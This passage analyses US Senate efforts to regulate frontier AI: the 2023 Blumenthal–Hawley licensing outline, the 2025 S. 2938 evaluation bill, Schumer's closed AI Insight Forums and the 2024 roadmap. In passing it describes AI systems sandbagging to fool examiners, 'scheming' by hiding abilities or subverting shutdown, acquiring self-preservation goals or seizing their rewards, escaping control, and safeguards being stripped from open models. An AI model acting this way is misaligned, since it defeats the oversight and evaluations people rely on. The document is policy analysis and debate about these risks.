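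The outline leaves unclear whether the body could refuse a license if the auditors found that a model gave real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. It includes no grounds for refusal, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. It is also unclear what the license would cover. Ossoff asked whether a company would need one to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it in a product. Smith thought it should mostly be a license to deploy, and compared a future "GPT-12" to a Boeing airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before United Airlines can fly it. The outline, however, refers to audits of "companies seeking licenses", which sounds more like a permit for Boeing than a certificate for each type of aircraft. A developer with such a permit might be able to release its next model without a new inspection.

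Once the model was on the market, the company would have been required to report adverse incidents. The outline doesn't define an incident, so if a user got around the safeguards and obtained instructions for a pathogen but never made anything, the company would have had to guess whether that counted. The outline also sets no deadline for reporting, and no penalty for failing to report or for releasing a model without a license.

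All of this assumes the company keeps the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download and run them. Dally told the September hearing that even very large models fit on a large USB drive. The body could then revoke the company's license but not recall the copies. The decision before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for others, but the outline has no rule for them.

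### Would a license protect the public or the incumbents?

The most common objection was that licensing would protect the companies asking for it. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, from June 2023, argued that only a handful of firms would be able to develop the best models under licensing, and that this would create its own dangers. For example, when thousands of applications run on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. An Understanding AI article also said a license could entrench Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to build foundation models. Smith conceded part of the point when he told senators that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies can have one.

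Supporters replied that a law could leave small developers alone. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models* reported that Altman wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below a significant capability threshold. The Center for AI Policy proposed a fast-track form for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that forecast demand or detect fraud. This is a good answer for general-purpose models, since a company that can afford to train one at the frontier can probably afford to have it tested. It is much weaker for the framework's high-risk uses, because a small facial-recognition company would need a license however little computing power it used.

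Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea to be able to release models without huge barriers. A threshold would protect most of them, but a group that wanted to publish the weights of a very capable model would still face the strictest scrutiny, because nobody could undo the release. No wording of the law could remove this burden on open-source developers at the frontier, so Congress would have to decide that it was justified.

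AI as Normal Technology also argued that licensing was unenforceable, because malicious developers would ignore the law and governments could find them only by monitoring data centers ever more closely as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the best open language models at the time, was trained on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, which the article estimated would cost less than $1 million. At the cloud prices it cited, the cost would be between about $800,000 and $2.3 million, so the estimate is at the low end, but many organizations could afford even the high figure. The article concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

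The concession matters because a few years' delay would be valuable if governments used it to prepare. In July, Amodei had warned that AI might make biological attacks possible within two to three years. The complaint about enforcement is also in tension with the complaint about monopoly. If anyone can train a capable model cheaply and in secret, a license cannot give the incumbents much of a monopoly. Both complaints can still be partly right if honest small companies obey the law and criminals don't. That would be the worst result, and it is more likely the lower Congress sets the threshold.

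Smith's endorsement of the framework could also raise suspicions of regulatory capture. His written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), praised it for combining strong public protection with support for innovation. AI as Normal Technology described the lobbying for licenses as capture already under way, since a licensing regime would give AI companies even more power in policy debates. But a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule works, and the framework had better defenses against capture than most critics of licensing acknowledged. Besides the conflict-of-interest rules, it would have let private citizens sue and might have let state attorneys general enforce the law. Either could have acted if the federal body was lenient with the industry.

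### Are the dangers definite enough to license against?

The objection that the risks are too vague is harder to answer. Drug approval relies on trials in which researchers give a known compound to patients with a known disease and record the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether approval regulation, which they define as a government license that depends at least partly on the results of required experiments, could work for frontier AI. They found that a simple version would fit poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the test, and it may then do things the examiners never saw. They also pointed to deep uncertainty, where nobody can put a reliable probability on the harm.

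Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), published two months after the framework, warned that agencies will not apply terms such as "dangerous capabilities" uniformly without clear guidance. Understanding AI had warned in May that a superhuman AI might trick an examiner by appearing weaker and more harmless than it is, since people who fear such systems expect them to be good at deception. A license would then falsely reassure the public about the system it was worried about.

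The best reply to this objection is that some catastrophic risks are much more definite than others. Examiners can ask biologists whether a model supplies the missing steps in making a weapon, and can check whether it can copy itself onto another computer. A law could have begun with those two abilities. It would not have dealt with a model that hides what it can do, and nobody at the 2023 hearings offered a test for that. The objection therefore holds against a license that certifies a model as safe in general, but not against one that a developer loses when its model fails a specific test.

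Constitutional law also requires similar precision. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told Understanding AI that the First Amendment would make it hard for the government to limit AI-generated misinformation. Courts would probably strike down any rule requiring a license to produce political speech with AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found that the First Amendment might protect some models or their outputs but would not rule out regulation. It also covers due process, which would require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. A statute about pathogens and self-copying would therefore be easier to defend in court than one about harmful content, which many senators had talked about.

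Other critics wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI instead, as IBM had proposed in May. Dally told Ossoff that a model choosing a medical procedure needs strict rules, while one that controls the temperature in a building does not. He added that a country can regulate the deployment of models more effectively than their creation, because people can train them in a data center anywhere. Regulating uses works for hospitals but not for Smith's virus model, since a terrorist would not apply for approval to use it. The two approaches are compatible, and Smith wanted rules for models, applications and the data centers that run them.

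Stanford HAI warned that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already had authority over AI. It preferred adverse event reporting and third-party audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without drastically expanding the government. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework also included incident reporting and audits, though its own oversight body would have done the auditing. Congress could have passed these measures without the licensing requirement, and they would have been useful. But incident reports come in after something has gone wrong, and an audit cannot keep a dangerous model off the market unless an official has the power to act on it.

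Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing would be insufficient on its own, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale. Raising the threshold to spare startups would have strengthened this criticism, while lowering it would have strengthened the complaint about incumbents. Congress could have settled that by picking a number, and it could have filled most of the other gaps just as directly, by choosing a host agency, setting a fine, authorizing a budget and defining "release" to include publishing the weights. Grounds for refusing a license were harder to set, because they depended on a science of testing that Amodei had described as immature. Congress could have told the agency to work out the standards itself, but a developer whose model was rejected would then have had ample room to challenge the decision in court.

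### S. 2938, the 2025 bill

Two years later the senators made most of these choices. Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025, and they were seeking a vote on it in 2026. Within 90 days of becoming law, the bill would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data, weights and other details on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system, including by releasing it as open source, without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

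The bill fills four of the gaps in the 2023 outline by specifying the threshold, the host agency, the penalty and the treatment of open weights. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that it contains no new funding, even though the testers it requires, who must have the skills of sophisticated attackers, would be expensive.

The bill also contains no grounds for refusal, because it creates no license for the department to refuse. The department would test the system and give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could still release a model even if the report found that it could help someone build a biological weapon. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the fines as applying to tools that operate without government clearance, but the bill has no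 clearance procedure. It would legally require developers to take part in pre-deployment evaluation. Hawley said at the time that testing and oversight would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", a more limited aim than deciding what companies may release.

In practice the difference might be less sharp. The bill does not specify when a developer has finished participating, so officials could perhaps delay a release by asking for more information. Chemical Facility Security News called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to become active regulation. "Certain" is too strong, since the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the bill did leave a path to licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards,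 certification and licensing requirements, and then update it every year. Congress would need to pass another law to adopt any of the recommendations.

The bill is far more explicit about loss of control than the outline. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, attempts by an adversary to turn a system into a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure. They also include "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The department would help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, and the bill names nationalization as one possibility. These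 provisions are much closer to what Bengio and Russell discussed in July 2023 than anything in the framework.

However, the bill is loosely drafted in places. It lists seven kinds of behavior that count as a loss-of-control scenario, and any one of them is enough. One is acting against an operator's instructions, which, on a literal reading, would include a chatbot answering in English after its operator told it to use French. Only one of the seven mentions harm to humanity. The program would measure how likely such incidents are, so nearly every model would score badly, and the scores would do little to help identify the dangerous ones.

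Timing is another weakness. The duty to participate applies to anyone who takes steps to start a training run, which is earlier than Smith's license to deploy. But the ban covers only releases outside the developer's custody. A company that kept cooperating with government testers could continue using a model internally even after they had caught it scheming. This is a serious omission because the danger may begin inside the laboratory.

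The threshold would also be hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models until Congress approved a new definition. The Center for AI Policy had warned in October 2023 that thresholds must adapt as algorithms become more efficient, and had wanted the oversight body to adjust them.

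The bill omits most of the rest of the 2023 framework. It has no independent body, since the energy secretary answers to the president, and it does not cover facial recognition or other high-risk uses of less powerful models. Companies would not have to maintain risk-management programs or report incidents. The bill also drops private lawsuits, the Section 230 provision, export controls, watermarks and the limits on AI for children. The framework would have put information about models into a public database, whereas the bill provides for classified testing.

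The senators pursued some of these ideas separately. In July 2025 they introduced a bill on personal data and the accountability of AI companies, according to Nextgov/FCW. In October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Other Senate negotiators revived the idea of letting the government stop a release, and were working on a draft that would let it block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

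## What the Senate's closed AI forums did with "doomsday scenarios"

While Blumenthal and Hawley worked publicly on a licensing plan, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was gathering advice in closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. He and three colleagues held nine of them between September and December 2023. They devoted the eighth to "doomsday scenarios" and invited some of the people most worried about extinction, along with some who thought the fear baseless.

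### Why Schumer wanted something other than hearings

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued that hearings would not be enough, because each senator gets five minutes to ask about a different issue, and AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He wanted the leading experts in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still write the bills. In July, he said the experts would talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*.

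At the May hearing, senators jumped between elections, copyright and children's safety, and hardly any of them discussed extinction long enough to test a witness's answer.

In the speech, Schumer called innovation the "north star" and presented safety largely as a condition for it, since people who did not trust AI would slow it down or stop it. After listing lost jobs, misinformation and new weapons, he mentioned the risk of being unable to manage the technology at all. "Guarding against doomsday scenarios" was on his first list of topics, which guaranteed the extinction warning a place on the agenda, though the process was meant above all to encourage innovation.

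Schumer's partners were Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republican Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They began with three briefings for senators over the summer, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate solely on AI. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. The four senators moderated and aimed to include companies, researchers, think tanks, unions and civil rights groups. More than 150 experts took part. The Senate published their written statements but no transcript of what they said.

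### 13 September: every hand in the room

The first forum had 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, and over 60 senators attended. Only the four hosts could question the guests, and the other senators could not make remarks, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. In the discussion that followed, Musk and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, raised existential risk. When Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand.

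Schumer took this as a message that Congress had to try to act, but the question was too broad to show much. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licenses that other companies favored. Musk wanted "a referee" and thought a new agency was likely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had planned to tell senators to examine existing laws before passing new ones, a source told Axios. All of them could raise a hand despite these different views on policy. The extinction statement had attracted signatures in May in much the same way, by leaving policy out.

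Talking to reporters afterward, Schumer listed bias, job losses and doomsday scenarios among the harms that only the government could guard against. In the same remarks, published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he said one guest had told the room that "transformational innovation" needed $32 billion. Eight months later, that was the headline figure in the working group's roadmap.

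The guest list drew immediate criticism. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, estimated the combined wealth in the room at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, told reporters that closed sessions for technology giants set a terrible precedent, according to Miller. Schumer replied that the group was balanced and included labor and civil rights leaders. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic there, thought the organizers had taken a lot of care over balance. She spoke at the forum about harms already occurring.

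The complaint about secrecy was a good one. But the executives critics complained about included Musk and Schmidt, who brought up the risk of extinction. A guest list closer to what the critics wanted might well have given that subject less time.

Senators' interest faded quickly. About 20 attended the second forum, in October, according to VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*. For the eighth, Miller lists only two besides the hosts, Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

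### 6 December: a number from every guest

Many people in Washington already saw the eighth forum's subject as a distraction from more ordinary risks, or as a scare tactic that helped big companies, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). The forum began at 10:30 a.m. and the national security forum at 3:00 p.m., according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*. The eighth forum gave its seventeen guests one hour for long-term risks and a second for solutions, an average of about seven minutes each if no senator spoke.

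In his opening remarks, published as *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass even the smartest humans. He asked the guests "what guardrails, if any", would prevent long-term harm. He also asked whether other countries would follow if the United States limited the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Both questions were reasonable, but the one about guardrails reopened an issue that Blumenthal and Hawley had treated as settled in September. Schumer rejected the usual comparisons, saying AI was neither as harmless as electricity nor, in most applications, as dangerous as nuclear power, and he asked for new metaphors. He hoped the guests would spend their time on "specific policy solutions".

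He then asked each guest for a "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would end in disaster for humanity. By Miller's account, he wanted a "p(hope)" as well, and gave them 30 seconds. One participant told Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* that it was "kind of surreal". The answers were all over the place, and some guests declined to give one. Schumer would not tell reporters his own number. (The question did not stay in the room. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described p(doom) as a gut-level question for lawmakers and millions of ordinary people.)

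The question was more direct than most that senators had asked in the hearings, but 30 seconds was too short for guests to defend the number they gave. Stuart Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people were choosing what would happen, not forecasting the weather. He also said that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest, and that he was surprised senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk. Nobody outside the room can check this without a record. The written statements support it only in part, because an investor dismissed the danger but two companies building the most advanced models sent people who took it seriously.

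Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, chose his guests very differently in September 2026. He planned a one-hour private briefing for senators with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that he had scheduled nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. That removes the conflict of interest, but senators don't hear the experts argue with skeptics, which was the best feature of Schumer's format.

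### Bourgon, Bengio and Russell: prove it is safe first

The Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests. These statements are the best evidence of what the experts disagreed about.

Malo Bourgon took the most extreme position. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the control of very capable AI since 2000. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that developers will probably soon build systems that beat people at most mental tasks, including science, persuasion and gaining power. He said nobody understands how such systems work, because developers grow them through training instead of designing them part by part. He concluded that a system smarter than people will end up in control if nobody knows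 how to set its goals. He thought human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built such a system before solving this problem, which might take generations of research. He did not think the models of 2023 posed an existential threat.

Bourgon asked for a federal office with the power to license frontier AI development. Until that office existed, companies would have to test for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could stop development in a national security emergency. He also wanted a registry of advanced chips. In answer to Schumer's question about other countries, he proposed a coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Members would use export controls to deny outsiders the chips and the means of making them, and no government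 or military would get an exemption. The plan is coherent, but it went far beyond what Congress could have enacted alone, and it depended on the military giving up something it badly wanted.

Yoshua Bengio raised a wider range of concerns. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he gave three ways an AI could acquire harmful goals: someone might deliberately tell it to preserve itself, developers might fail to instill the safety limits they intended, or training might teach it to seize control of its own rewards. He wrote that people could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another to keep up with competitors, and that even an AI that obeyed perfectly would be dangerous if someone used it to seek military or political dominance.

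He mainly asked that developers of potentially catastrophic systems show scientific evidence of safety before full training as well as before deployment, much as a drug company must for a new medicine. He wrote that companies would have much less reason to invest in safety if the government had to find the faults instead. He wanted a regulator to hold a one-way off-switch and to decide whether a powerful model could become open source. He also proposed several nonprofit laboratories, funded by democratic governments, to develop safe AI that could defend people against dangerous AI.

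Bengio had collected reassuring arguments and said he would like to be convinced by one. A common suggestion is to unplug a misbehaving system. He answered that an unscrupulous developer might want the behavior, and that an honest one might be making too much money to switch the system off. He also conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about a danger nobody has reproduced in a laboratory.

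Russell agreed about the burden of proof but would apply it later, before release. He admitted in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that "safe" was too general a requirement, so he proposed starting with a few obviously unacceptable behaviors. He had named some in July, such as self-copying, and now added revealing classified information. He would also require every copy of an open-source model to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. A determined user could probably disable both, since according to Bengio it cost only a few hundred dollars to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2.

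Russell told skeptics that preparing too early does little harm compared with preparing too late. He also told Miller that people may doubt the risk if they know how to solve the control problem, and nobody in the room had claimed to.

These three were the forum's strongest advocates of limits, but a senator writing one bill would have had to choose between their requests. Russell's rule would let a company train any system and keep it in the laboratory. Bengio's would stop the company before full training. Bourgon's coalition would ban smarter-than-human systems for everyone, possibly including Bengio's public laboratories, until scientists agreed.

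### Kaplan and Mądry: measure the danger as models improve

Anthropic and OpenAI sent people who treated catastrophe as a serious possibility but asked Congress for almost nothing.

In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that systems nearly as intelligent as their designers may be hard to control, and that rapid progress would disrupt jobs and the balance of power between countries. He expected the computing power used for the largest models to grow much more, because it had been growing tenfold a year and training still cost far less than the Hubble telescope. He acknowledged that nearly everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong.

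Anthropic's answer was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. It ranks models by their potential for catastrophe, using levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Higher levels require stricter security and stronger evidence of safety. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its precautions, it would have to pause training. Kaplan hoped other companies would adopt similar policies and called such policies a "prototype" for possible regulation. He answered calls for companies to hold back by saying that safety researchers need the most advanced models, since the worst problems may not appear in weaker ones.

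Aleksander Mądry, who led OpenAI's new Preparedness team, responded to people who thought the fears were speculation by trying to move the discussion from hypothetical scenarios to measurement. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) describes plans to track four dangers: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models acting on their own. OpenAI would set thresholds that would trigger changes in how it developed and released models. Mądry did not ask Congress for a law, although OpenAI's chief executive had told senators seven months earlier that he favored creating a licensing agency.

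Both policies had a weakness that Bourgon pointed out in his own statement. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, and it has an enormous financial incentive to keep going. Unlike the licensing framework, the policies did offer a worked example of which abilities to test for and what should follow from the result. Congress could have required companies to keep such policies and let an outside body check them, but neither man proposed it.

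### Ng, Casado and Omaar: the fears are exaggerated

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he compared AI models to electric motors. A motor can drive a blender, a car or a weapon, and governments regulate those products without regulating motors by horsepower. He argued that Congress should likewise regulate medical devices and self-driving cars that use AI, not large models themselves.

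He also showed how he would estimate the risk of an AI takeover over the next 100 years. First, a leading system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he put at less than 1 in 1,000. Other leading systems would then have to fail to catch it (less than 1 in 100), and it would have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying the three gives:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

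At that rate, Ng noted, one would expect such an extinction about once in a billion years.

The method is good because it makes people say which step they doubt. But each later figure has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A system able to plan humanity's destruction would probably also be unusually good at hiding from other systems and getting weapons, so the second and third figures could be much higher than they look on their own. If all three were 1 in 10, the answer would be 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's figure. Ng called his assumptions debatable and said the calculation was an illustration.

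He said a chatbot's help with biological weapons would be like its advice on winning an Olympic medal, which is to find a good coach and train hard. The laboratory work would still be very difficult. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be mass-producing cheap cures before a poorly funded terrorist could make a weapon. Amodei had told senators in July that AI might soon supply the missing steps. Testing could help settle this factual dispute.

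Ng wanted Congress to fund the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify realistic scenarios and estimate their probabilities. He also wanted Congress to require platforms with many users to share information with researchers and journalists. He would not have regulated a model while it was still in a company's data center, before anyone built a product on it. Bengio wanted to regulate models at that stage. They disagreed about whether an AI can do serious harm before anyone puts it to use.

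Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, listed "AI doomerism" among the greatest technological risks of the era. He warned in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that licensing would help large companies shut out startups and that heavy regulation would give China the lead. He wanted Congress to show restraint, especially toward open-source AI, which he considered safer because thousands of people can search the code for flaws.

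Casado responded to the worry that nobody understands how AI models reach their conclusions by saying that recent advances had "now solved this problem". This was false, and Kaplan, whose company was working on the problem, described it the same day as very difficult. The error also weakens the case for open source. Outsiders can read ordinary code, but a model consists mostly of billions of numbers that even its makers cannot interpret.

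Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was more careful. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compared talk of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she thought halting the research would have been a mistake. The comparison shows that frightening predictions about new technology can be wrong, but it doesn't show that this one is, and Omaar did not say it did. Experts disagreed and policymakers could not know who was right, she wrote, so policymakers would have to contend with the risk.

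She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would define AGI, design tests for it, and plan whom to notify if anyone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily. The institute would cost little, and nobody would have to believe that AGI was near to support it. For Bourgon, though, a warning issued once the system existed would come too late.

Ng and Casado both put the charge of regulatory capture in writing, but attendees told Miller that the room quickly dismissed it.

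### Haven: begin with the people AI already harms

Janet Haven directs Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she objected that the doomsday scenarios were unprovable and unfalsifiable, though she did not call them impossible. By contrast, she wrote, officials who tried to prevent nuclear war already had clear evidence of what the weapons did. She argued that the scenarios should not distract Congress from biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and abuses in policing.

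Her proposals would also have helped the people she disagreed with. She wanted Congress to require rigorous testing, evaluation and reporting, and to establish that nobody should use a system that fails. She argued that the same rules would help officials find new dangers, and called the option of not using AI "irreplaceable" for people worried about existential threats. As an example, she cited researchers who had tested whether generative AI could help create poisons and biological weapons. Their work counts against her claim that the threats are unfalsifiable, because they had found a way to investigate one.

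Haven also pointed out that even when a system does exactly what its developer intends, the intention may be bad, a problem the technical experts mostly did not address. She wanted companies to involve the public in deciding what AI is for. Bengio shared her worry about power, although he reached it by the opposite line of reasoning.

On mandatory testing, Haven agreed much more with Bourgon, Bengio and Russell than with Casado. Her proposal resembled the framework Amodei had described in July. A similar bill might have won support from both camps if its tests had covered catastrophic abilities from the start. If the bill had left those tests out, Congress could have met Haven's first priority without going on to address catastrophic risk.

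### Schumer's four points of agreement

*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists four points that Schumer thought everyone could agree on. First, AI could do great good but also carried immediate and long-term risks. Second, competition from open-source developers could help make AI safer if leading companies took a more open approach. Third, Congress must "create and enforce guardrails" on long-term risks, as well as on bias and misinformation, to stop unscrupulous companies from dragging everyone down. Fourth, research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, was key to reducing existential risk, so the government should help ensure it happened quickly and in the United States.

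The third point was firmer than his opening because he had dropped "if any." The fourth accepted existential risk as a proper concern of government and matched what Bengio and Bourgon had written about research. Casado would have found it hard to agree with either point.

There was no consensus on the second point. Bengio had warned that open-sourcing the most capable models could lead to catastrophe, and Russell had warned that open models dramatically increased every risk he listed. Schumer's position on this was much closer to Casado's and Ng's.

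Schumer had asked for specific policy solutions, and the guests had given him many in writing. His summary included no license, required test, burden of proof, off-switch, chip registry or international agreement, and neither Haven's reporting rules nor Omaar's institute. Everyone could support guardrails because Schumer did not say what they were, just as everyone had raised a hand in September when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI.

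He told reporters afterward that some guests were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected, according to Axios, but he did not name them. This may be because Bourgon and Kaplan both wrote that existing systems were not the problem. They meant that Congress still had time to prepare, but a busy senator could easily take it as permission to wait. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* also reported a calm tone and a clear divide among the panelists. Young concluded that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a way to measure them.

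### What a closed room could and could not produce

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected the first forum to be "a nothingburger" but told reporters she had learned a lot, according to Miller. Staff, who draft bills, also attended, with about 60 at the second forum. The eighth forum spent two hours on catastrophic risk, which none of the public hearings had done.

They also built relationships, and not only with people who wanted limits. Young later appeared on stage with Casado at a conference held by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published the conversation. Young said the forums had led his colleagues to embrace regulation with a "light touch" and had helped "keep certain colleagues honest" who might otherwise have moved aggressively to regulate. He said at least half the time had gone to AI's benefits, and that perhaps it should have been more. When Casado asked for his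 p(doom), he said it was low "but not non-existent", and that Congress should study such dangers much better before taking costly action. This is one organizer talking to a friendly audience, so it can't show what Schumer intended, but it does show that the same sessions that discussed extinction could leave a senator more cautious about acting on it.

Without a transcript, nobody could hold the participants to what they had said. In May, Gary Marcus had publicly pointed out that Altman was avoiding a question, and Altman had to answer. If someone corrected Casado about the black-box problem in December, only the people in the room know. Voters also can't find out which senators pressed for limits and which argued against them.

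The working group could not advance a bill by vote either. Young had promised before the first forum that committees would stay "in the driver's seat", as VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported. After the last forum, Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but declined to name them. He told Axios that committees would be less willing to take them up if the four senators claimed ownership first. Withholding the names may have been good tactics, but it left the public with no text to support or oppose.

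Blumenthal and Hawley had already outlined a licensing plan three months earlier, with an oversight body that closely resembled the office Bourgon proposed. Neither senator appears on Miller's list of those who came to hear Bourgon.

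## What the May 2024 roadmap kept, weakened and left out

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum. It contains no draft law. The senators presented it as a set of "areas of consensus" that Senate committees might turn into bills, and said the list was not exhaustive. Two Democrats and two Republicans had to sign it, so one senator's objection could keep a proposal out without readers learning who had objected.

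### Where the pages went

The roadmap's recommendations fill 16 of its 31 pages. Most of the rest is an introduction, the names of the forum guests and short summaries of the forums. The first of the eight sections of recommendations, on innovation, takes up a little over four pages. The next five cover the workforce, high-impact uses (such as health care), elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The seventh, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", has the heading closest to the subject of the eighth forum and takes up about a page and a half. The last section, on national security, takes up almost three pages.

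The roadmap's bullet points are divided less evenly than its pages. Of the 85, 32 are under innovation, 13 under national security and six under safeguarding. This count slightly understates the senators' attention to catastrophic risk, because some of the money under innovation would go to work on it. They wanted to fund the AI Safety Institute at NIST, model-evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and work to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse.

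The roadmap's most common verb is "encourages", since a working group can't give a committee orders. Even the $32 billion a year is a level that the senators encourage the Appropriations Committee and the executive branch to reach. But the spending recommendations are much more specific than the safeguarding ones. They include an amount, a list of agencies, a legislative route and several bills cited by number, among them the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize a shared computing resource for academic researchers. In the safeguarding section, the senators encourage committees to "investigate", "explore" and "consider", and cite no bills. They did not mention the licensing framework, which was eight months old by then.

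The senators took firm positions on regulation when they agreed on it. They supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what it should cover, and they wrote that the government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of the AI systems it buys. The roadmap contains no equally definite recommendation for companies that release powerful models to the public.

### What became of the forum's requests

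The table compares the main requests experts made around the eighth forum with the text of the roadmap. Liability had its own forum in November, but the table includes it because Blumenthal and Hawley had made it a central part of their framework.

| Request | What the roadmap has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A license for frontier models | Nothing | Absent |
| Mandatory testing before release | Committees should work out when a requirement would be justified | Weakened |
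| An oversight body that can stop a model | Committees should explore whether a center for sharing information is needed | Absent |
| Legal liability for harm | Committees should consider whether new or clearer standards are needed | Weakened |
| Limits on releasing the most capable models openly | Committees should investigate the effects of different release choices | Weakened |
| A registry of advanced chips | Committees should look into security mechanisms on the chips themselves | Weakened |
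| Public money for safety research | Funding for testing, the AI Safety Institute and "trustworthy AI" | Mostly kept |

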